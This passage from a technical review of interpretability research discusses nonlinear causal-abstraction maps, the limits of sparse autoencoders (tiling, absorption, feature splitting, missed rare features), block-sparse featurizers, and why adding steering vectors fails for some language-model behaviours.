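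The first experiments used a small network that receives two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that checks each pair separately fit the network much worse in the third layer when the maps were linear, but almost perfectly in every layer when they were nonlinear. The most complex map also achieved over 80% on a network with random weights.

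The next experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the algorithm matched the untrained models perfectly at every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

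In the largest model, an eight-layer map fitted nearly perfectly throughout training, even during the roughly 3,000 steps before the model began to learn the task. The fit of the linear map rose along with the model's accuracy. The linear map therefore seems to better reflect what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

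Several restrictions could make nonlinear maps informative again. The most practical is to test them on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the new names, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. Researchers can also penalise complicated maps, or check how well a map of the same size fits randomly shuffled labels, as they have done with probes. Neither method determines how much complexity is too much. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tries to base a more principled limit on the fact that two networks can perform the same computation in different coordinates.

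Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, especially whether it helps predict behaviour in new situations. They also point out that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a network treats two different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer, a simple algorithm that compares faces lets us say that the network has misrepresented them. A more flexible map could match the network to an algorithm that includes this mistake as an exception. That algorithm would fit better, but the mistake would no longer count as an error.

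The onion code shows that a nonlinear hypothesis can be specific enough to test. Csordás and colleagues derived the code's form from the way the gates closed, before they trained the edit. At width 64 the edit has 2,176 learned parameters, about as many as the 2,016 needed to specify a rotation in 64 dimensions, so it was not much more flexible than the linear edits that failed.

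## What sparse autoencoders recover and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that no researcher has named, but using one requires assuming that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary. Where this assumption holds, an SAE can find a model's features even when they outnumber the dimensions of the activation space. Researchers call an SAE's learned units latents to distinguish them from the model's own features.

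### Why sparsity can undo superposition

Suppose a model stores three features in a plane, in directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active at a time, the activations lie along three rays from the origin. An SAE can reconstruct each activation with a single latent only if its dictionary vectors point along those rays. With any other three vectors, some activations need two latents, which increases the sparsity penalty. If all three features varied at once, the activations would fill the plane, and the original directions could not be identified from them.

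Recovery is harder when several features are active together. In the pentagon described earlier, features 0 and 2 jointly produce the same activation as a weaker feature 1 alone, so the sparsest explanation is the wrong one. The directions therefore need to be close to perpendicular. A classical condition, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume in a version for subspaces, guarantees recovery of s active features if every overlap between directions is below

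1/(2s − 1)

Recovery of the active features is guaranteed if any two feature directions overlap by less than 0.053 when ten features are active, or less than 0.0017 when 300 are active, the upper end of what Templeton and colleagues saw on a typical token. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so the condition offers no guarantee for a large model. An SAE may still do well without meeting it, because the condition covers the worst case.

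The guarantee also assumes a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation. An SAE's encoder instead computes each latent with a single dot product and a ReLU. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the dictionaries of published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and replaced their encoders with a search. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%, so the simple encoder accounts for little of what these SAEs miss.

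Features also have to appear in different combinations, because no dictionary could separate two that always occurred together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that optimizing for sparsity also favors merging features that often, but not always, occur together.

### Slicing up a circle

A circular feature breaks the assumption that features are single directions. Two perpendicular vectors span the circle's plane, but latents can't be negative, so covering both coordinates takes four vectors, pointing up, down, left and right. A point at angle θ on a circle of radius one then needs strengths of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. If N vectors of length one are spread evenly around the circle, each point needs at most two of them, its neighbours on either side, and their strengths add up on average to

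tan(π/N) ÷ (π/N)

| Vectors around the circle | Average total strength | Highest total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 |

All three dictionaries rebuild the circle exactly, but the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total strength of the activations, so training favours more vectors. Two vectors at right angles partly cancel when added, while two close neighbours cancel almost not at all. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, under this penalty, there is always an extra vector that lowers the loss, even when the dictionary already has a complete set of coordinates for the feature.

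The proof doesn't cover the common TopK design, which keeps the k strongest latents instead of using a penalty. But a second result applies whenever a feature has fewer latents available than dimensions. For example, if only one latent can be active for each point on a circle, it takes 32 vectors to keep every error below 10% of the radius and 315 to keep it below 1%. Two coordinates would represent the circle exactly, but no finite number of these vectors can.

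Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found this kind of tiling, with each latent active on one arc. They were concerned about its effect on the rest of the dictionary. If a circular feature is active on 1% of tokens and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, going from 8 to 24 latents reduces the average loss by about 0.000003 per added latent. A latent for an ordinary on-or-off feature reduces it by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. Each added circle latent therefore reduces the loss more than a latent for any on-or-off feature that occurs less than about once in 290,000 tokens.

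These gains soon become small on a circle, because the excess over a total strength of 1 falls as the inverse square of the number of latents. Shapes with more dimensions can take up far more latents, and for some that Michaud and colleagues tested, the loss was still falling with thousands of latents. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the common manifolds take a growing share of the dictionary. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

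Nobody has measured α or β for a language model, so it is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this. More encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, their SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Points on the weekday circle in GPT-2 vary in this way, because the circle widens as the feature becomes more active.

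### Tiling in a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a curved feature, or manifold, if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error, and the group is no larger than the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so capturing it would take two latents if their strengths could be negative. In tiling, different latents cover different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the regions barely overlap, and dilution when they overlap so much that several latents are largely redundant.

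They prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if reconstruction is good, some k dictionary vectors span that subspace, and every pair of dictionary vectors overlaps by less than 1/(2k − 1). The theorem assumes a suitable dictionary, which training may not produce. For example, 24 vectors around a circle are only 15 degrees apart, so neighbours overlap by 0.97, well above the limit of 0.33 for a plane (k = 2).

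In artificial data with 48 known shapes, four of them present in each sample, SAEs captured the shapes best when an intermediate number of latents could be active. SAEs with very few active latents shattered the shapes, and SAEs with many diluted them. A researcher working with a real model doesn't know the right number, and it may differ between features.

Bhalla and colleagues then looked at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the circle of weekdays, they found a helix of years, curves for temperature and age, a tree-like arrangement of places by country, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue running around it. For several of these, they steered the model by moving its activation from the average for one range of values to the average for the next, and the output changed gradually, for example from "cold" towards "hot".

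They trained SAEs of five designs on this layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept those that explained most of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

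Their paper also contains an impossibility result for a different kind of SAE, one that represents each activation as a weighted average of landmark points. If every activation is the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a colour circle, in perpendicular planes, then a landmark that lies among the activations must stand for a combination, such as "Monday and red". Its colour part keeps it away from the weekday circle by at least the colour circle's radius, less the allowed error. Such an SAE therefore describes the combinations and never separates the two features. Ordinary SAEs avoid this problem because their latents' strengths don't have to add up to one, so the weekday latents can contribute the same amount whatever the colour.

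Using one latent per region can be appropriate. If weekdays are seven spokes with nothing meaningful between them, as Gupta and colleagues found for Llama, seven latents describe them better than two coordinates. Tiling loses information when the positions in between matter, as they do for temperature.

### Features too rare to find

Sparse autoencoders may also miss most of the features that are single directions. In the Anthropic update that discussed multidimensional features, Chris Olah gave the example of an SAE with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah compared the missing features to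 dark matter because they may be the vast majority, yet each is so rare that researchers may never be able to isolate it.

An SAE may miss a rare feature because a latent for it hardly reduces the average loss, or because the feature never appears in the training data. Bhalla and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, which would probably not include a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. But the estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead identify a shop by combining more general features, such as its neighbourhood, its type of business and the words in its name, and then a much smaller dictionary would be enough.

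Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined what SAEs leave out. For SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B, they tried to predict the error (the activation minus its reconstruction) from the activation with a linear map. This should work if the error consists of missing features with their own nearly perpendicular directions, because a linear map can pick out those directions and drop the rest.

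About half of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) error could be predicted, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. In middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, which is consistent with wider SAEs picking up features that narrower ones missed. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size, and if that trend continues, a larger dictionary will never remove it. In some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank a little.

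The two parts also differ slightly in other ways. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

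The source of this error is unclear. Tiling could contribute, because the gap between a point on a circle and the nearest dictionary vector changes direction many times around the circle, and no linear map can reproduce that. But narrower tiles would leave smaller gaps, so tiling alone doesn't explain why the error stays constant as the dictionary grows. Codes like the onion representation are a more speculative possible explanation.

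### Latents with gaps

SAEs can fail even when every feature is a direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because another latent responds specifically to "Lily". This failure, called feature absorption, results from the sparsity penalty.

Let f be the model's direction for "female name" and l its direction for "Lily", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "Mary" is f, and the activation for "Lily" is f + l, since Lily is also a female name. Two dictionaries can rebuild both names exactly:

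| Dictionary vectors | Strengths for "Mary" | Strengths for "Lily" | Total for "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f and l | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| f and (f + l)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The first dictionary matches the model's features, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The second is also easy for an encoder to learn. With encoder direction f − l, the "female name" latent gets 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "Lily". The second dictionary works only if "Lily" never occurs without "female name", because an activation of l alone would require a negative strength for f, which the ReLU rules out.

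The model in this example fits the strong linear hypothesis perfectly, and a linear probe along f would recognise every female name. Someone using the latent to monitor for female names would miss every Lily, and examples of the latent firing would not reveal this, because they would all be female names.

In feature splitting, the general latent disappears altogether. An SAE might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the model uses the general concept. *Tree SAE* notes that larger SAEs split more, so the extra capacity needed for rare features also breaks up common ones. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split features and still score well on the usual evaluations, so splitting can be hard to notice.

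*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to an objective that scores each activation separately, and so doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent whenever the same concept appears. The paper adds a penalty based on how latents behave across a batch of activations, and reports much less of both problems with no loss of reconstruction quality.

SAEs that differ only in their random seed can also learn substantially different latents. Tiling would produce some of this variation, because rotating all 24 vectors around a circle by five degrees lets them reconstruct it just as well, so their exact positions are a matter of chance. Bhalla and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they compared their SAEs of different designs. The dictionary vectors matched poorly, but the shapes the SAEs recovered for a given manifold were very similar. Individual latents may therefore be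 unstable even where the structure they jointly describe is stable.

### Reading latents in groups

One defence of SAEs is based on this agreement. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, so it keeps the information about a curved feature, spread over several latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of the temperature curve, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but only the latents together show that the model represents temperature as a continuous quantity.

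The groups are hard to find. The search that found the weekday circles in GPT-2 grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. This can work for a finely tiled circle, where each vector resembles its neighbours, but vectors on opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions. If an SAE instead captures a manifold with a few coordinates, the vectors for those coordinates may all be perpendicular. In both cases, similarity alone can miss that the latents belong together.

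Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents fire together. Simple counts are misleading, because some latents fire on almost everything, and unrelated concepts often share a text. They therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is then proportional to

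exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents once the model has accounted for all the others. A positive J means that they tend to fire together, as coordinates of one manifold would. A strongly negative J means that they exclude each other, as latents for Monday and Thursday would. Either is a sign that the two belong to the same manifold.

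The researchers compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, separated the three groups more clearly than the other three measures, including similarity of dictionary vectors. This test was small, but the Ising method then recovered the colour and temperature groups from a full dictionary without labels. It also found an unanticipated group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

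Some groups of latents look meaningful but fail further tests. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups that form a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, where each corner represents a distinct state and the points inside represent mixtures of those states. Of 13 promising groups, five passed a prediction test on at least one dataset, while no control group passed. Steering also supported the interpretation for only one of those five. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the links between latents less clear.

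### Subspaces as units

The alternative is to build the groups into the method. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), whose dictionaries consist of small subspaces, or blocks. The reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each Dᵢ contains a few vectors and each zᵢ is a list of coordinates, one per vector. In the simplest version, the featurizer keeps the k blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates inside an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so there is no reward for cutting a circle into slices. The length of zᵢ shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is.

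In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that single blocks of a block-sparse featurizer recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape in artificial sums of known shapes. An SAE recovered about 53%, even with its best few latents selected for each shape.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the researchers counted how many bits each method needs to describe activations from the vision model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Blocks needed fewer, mainly because identifying a block takes fewer bits than identifying each of its vectors. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three vectors, an SAE with the same number of vectors has to specify which 30 of 3,000 are active, which takes about 239 bits. The best block size was two to four dimensions, and blocks with 16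 dimensions used only two to four of them on average.

Earlier work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves within a narrow range of angles. One block covered every angle. It also contained patterns that repeat two or three times per full turn, which explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

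In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the method on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved. They gave the SAE as many parameters as the BSF and tried two ways of grouping the SAE's latents after training. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered, first when features occurred independently and then when some tended to occur together.

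| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovers much of the difference, which supports the defence of SAEs, but it is less reliable when concepts occur together, as they do in real text. The BSF's score is well below the 93% or more that Fel and colleagues reported, even though the researchers had matched the block size and the number of active blocks to the data. Across ten random seeds, the BSF recovered lines, spheres, helices and tori almost every time, but it often split other shapes between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features.

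Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. They had less success keeping unrelated features in separate blocks. When every block has three dimensions, up to three unrelated one-dimensional features can end up in the same block. Using blocks of different sizes should help, but in each version they tried, training failed to match features to blocks of the right size. In real vision models, most features were still split, so they had to switch off several blocks at once to see an effect.

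Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity suits language directly, because blocks don't capture its structure in time. The evidence from language models so far is mixed. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar method on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, adding a penalty that lets training set the number of dimensions in each group. In Mistral, they identified 77 latents of an ordinary SAE that responded to the names of months, but only eight groups that did, and in the main group all twelve months formed a ring. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, the groups showed less absorption, and a few coordinates predicted more accurately which words belong to a concept, but the groups reconstructed the activations less well.

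## Why adding a vector fails to steer some behaviour

If a behaviour corresponded to a single direction, adding that direction to a model's activations should strengthen the behaviour whatever the input. But steering vectors work well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and on some inputs they weaken the behaviour they were meant to strengthen. A curved feature or a badly made vector would cause such failures, so they count against the linear representation hypothesis only once researchers have ruled out the other explanations.

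### What an average difference contains

The usual steering vector is one average activation minus another. In the most common version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the texts come in pairs that share a question x but end in different answers: one answer, y₊, shows the behaviour and the other, y₋, does not. With a as the activation at the answer's token, the vector is the average difference over N pairs:

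v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

If activations are sums of feature directions, the steering vector v contains every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets of answers. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for politeness, but the polite answers also happen to be more formal. Adding the vector then makes the model more formal as well. Averaging doesn't remove the formality because it cancels only differences that vary from pair to pair. If the change needed to make an answer polite also varies this way, averaging can cancel the politeness too.

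### A strong push in a crowded space

Even a perfect vector for one feature disturbs other features that overlap with it. In the pentagon of five features, adding feature 0's direction once raises each neighbour's reading by 0.309, which the bias cancels. Adding it twice raises each reading by 0.62, leaving about 0.31 after the bias, so both neighbours switch on.

Adding the same vector can erase a feature that was already active. Suppose feature 2 is active at full strength when we add twice feature 0's direction. The reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to −0.62, so it switches off. The reading for feature 1, which lies between features 0 and 2, rises to 0.93, or 0.62 after the bias. The output therefore shows features 0 and 1 instead of the intended 0 and 2.

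Overlaps in a real model are much smaller, but steering vectors can be long. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used strengths between 100 and 575 to steer Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. A vector of length 300 changes the reading along a typical random direction by about 5, up or down. Whether that matters depends on how strong the model's features normally are and on the thresholds at which later neurons activate. Interference can therefore cause steering that works at low strength to fail at high strength, even if every feature is linear.

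### Three days after Wednesday

Curvature causes a different failure, which a small example with weekdays shows. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is

(−0.90, 0.43) − (1, 0) = (−1.90, 0.43)

Adding this vector to Monday gives Thursday exactly. If the vector meant "three days later", adding it to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), would give Saturday. Instead it gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is 2.5 from the centre and closest to Thursday.

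"Three days later" is a rotation by 154 degrees, which moves each day in a different direction. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the correct differences for the seven starting days average to exactly zero. Multiplying by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix would carry out the rotation for every day, so the failure does not extend to all linear methods.

Stopping partway along the straight path from Monday to Thursday also causes trouble, because the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. Real activations do move inwards when a sentence leaves the day uncertain, but in the tests by Gupta and colleagues they stayed much farther out on average.

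A researcher can still set the day to a particular value, as Engels and colleagues did. But we should expect a fixed vector to fail when the desired change is relative to the current value, or when the steering strength is too low to move the activation all the way to its target.

### Inputs that go the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and tried every layer to find the best one for each model. For each question, they measured the score of the desired answer minus that of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

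For every behaviour, some inputs had negative slopes. In several datasets almost half did, which an average over the whole dataset would hide.

The format of the answers was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B", so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet many vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, it also mattered whether the desired answer was yes or no. These effects explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

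Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. For behaviours that were hard to steer, Tan and colleagues suggested that the data might be poor, that the model might not represent the behaviour linearly, or that the model might represent it as several separate behaviours.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tried to predict when steering fails, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. The thesis concludes that a linear direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour.

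The weekday example fits that conclusion, since its seven differences point in seven directions. But differences would also point in different directions if the pairs were noisy, or if a dataset mixed two behaviours that each had its own linear direction. The wording of the training prompts is less likely to be the cause of steering failures, because seven styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

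### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the cause in how the rest of the model responds to a steering vector. They chose a target token that would begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as −log P(target). If the steering vector changes by a small amount u, the loss changes by approximately

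g · u + ½ uᵀHu

where g is the slope of the loss and the matrix H, the steering Hessian, measures how the slope itself changes. H has large eigenvalues along a few "sharp" directions. Along these, a small change to the vector can alter the output greatly, and the researchers argue that the effect varies erratically from input to input.

One experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. Steering with only the part of the CAA vector that lay along each condition's 15 sharpest directions reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs.

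Those rates are less striking than they look, because random vectors also produced reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The paper's formula counts an input as a reversal if an unwanted token is more probable than the target token after steering. An input where the unwanted token was already more probable would therefore count as a reversal even if the vector had no effect.

The effect of removing the sharp part is better evidence. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the CAA vector's squared length, so removing it barely changed the vector's direction. Yet the remaining vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on longer generated text. At layer 13 of Mistral, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Llama, the steered output also diverged from the unsteered output only a quarter to a third as much once the sharp part was removed. Some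 of the improvement could therefore come from a gentler intervention, which a lower steering strength might also have achieved.

For sycophancy, the goal was honest disagreement with a misconception, but the CAA vector pointed the wrong way in all three models. Keeping only its flattest components corrected the sign at the best layer. Each vector came from only 20 pairs, so some may have been poor.

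The curvature in this study describes the model's response, not the shape of the concept. Even a concept stored along a straight line could have a steering vector with a harmful sharp part, so these failures don't show that the behaviours are nonlinear.

### How much a better vector helps

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

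3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The table sets the average steering score beside each method's ability to detect the concepts in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight updates (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
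| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe, the difference of means and the trained vector detected concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. Emneby and colleagues had found the same mismatch between detection and steering in a much smaller network. Using labelled examples to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

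The comparison between the difference of means and ReFT-r1 is the most informative about linearity. ReFT-r1 trains its vector both to detect the concept and to make text containing the concept more probable when the vector is added. Both methods steer by adding a multiple of one fixed vector at the same layers of the same models, but ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high. The difference of means must therefore have failed on at least some concepts that a single direction could steer.

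The layer matters too. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

Choosing latents more carefully can also improve steering with autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange sites. They kept the best matches among the latents that also appeared to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA had done in *AxBench*, though worse than prompting.

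The comparison favours the latents, because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts while the researchers kept only the latents that fitted a tag well. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests those labels were easier. But even with their original published labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones, so some of the earlier failure came from the choice of latents.

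Steering methods usually add a vector with the same strength at every token, which also limits how well they work. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. When they trained a method to choose the strength for each token from its activation, it outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

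The success of steering also depends on how specifically the behaviour is described. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering vectors could match or beat prompting on the broadest descriptions of a behaviour but did worse than prompting on detailed ones. Prompting scored about 3.0 on both. However, scoring below prompting is weak evidence about how a model represents a concept, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

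### Following the curve

If the shape of a concept causes the failure, steering along that shape should work better than steering in a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line.

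The answer changed smoothly along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any day.

To measure this, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's probabilities without steering. They added up the distances between the steered probabilities and this curve along the whole path, so a lower total means more natural output.

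| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve did 2.8 times better than the straight line on average. The researchers then worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output change naturally from one answer to another. The paths they found lay closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line. For weekdays, the curve explained the shape of these paths with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

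Both methods start and finish at the same points, so steering along the straight line still reaches Thursday. Steering around the circle improves the values in between, which matters most to someone who wants a partial change. The experiment used a late layer, and in early layers even steering around the circle changes the answer in steps.

### The shape of a belief

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity whose intermediate values are meaningful. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 300 and 700. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about the distribution. The activations formed one curve when they varied the mean with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another when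 they varied the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing the spread. Straight-line steering subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the distribution had become much too wide. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. They show the improvement in plots but don't summarise it in a single number.

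This model sometimes produces a wide distribution without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the straight line is still a poor way to change only the mean, but some of the states it produces may be ones the model also reaches without steering.

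Linear probes work well here despite the curvature. A set of probes for the different means was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got steadily worse at separating larger neighbouring means, so each stretch of the curve has its own useful direction. The researchers also could not rebuild the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding the two curves together. Unlike the weekday circle alone, this result counts against Olah's addition condition.

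### Curves for less tidy behaviours

Most behaviours that people want to steer have no known order, unlike days and numbers. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that does not need such an order. It describes each activation with a few coordinates that depend on products of the activation's entries, so a straight step in these coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space. After the step, the method converts the result approximately back to an activation and restores the part that the coordinates leave out.

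The researchers compared this with adding a difference of means in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the target answer to a two-choice question. The last four show the increase in the score out of 100 that a language model assigned to free-form answers.

| Behaviour | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
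|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions, but in only three of the eight on free-form answers, with one tie. In Phi, the straight vector moved the two-choice answers by less than three points, so some of the curved method's large gains there may reflect a weak baseline.

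Raval and colleagues also estimated how much longer the path between two activations is when it follows the data instead of a straight line. The ratio of the two lengths was often well above one, and they took this as evidence against linear representation. But their estimate deliberately lengthens paths through regions where their fitted models disagree, so a high ratio could come from either gaps in the data or a curved concept.

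They also grouped the activations for one behaviour into clusters and calculated a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one, so a single vector was a compromise between them. A curved representation would cause this, but so would several separate groups of inputs that each need a different vector.

### Outside the usual region

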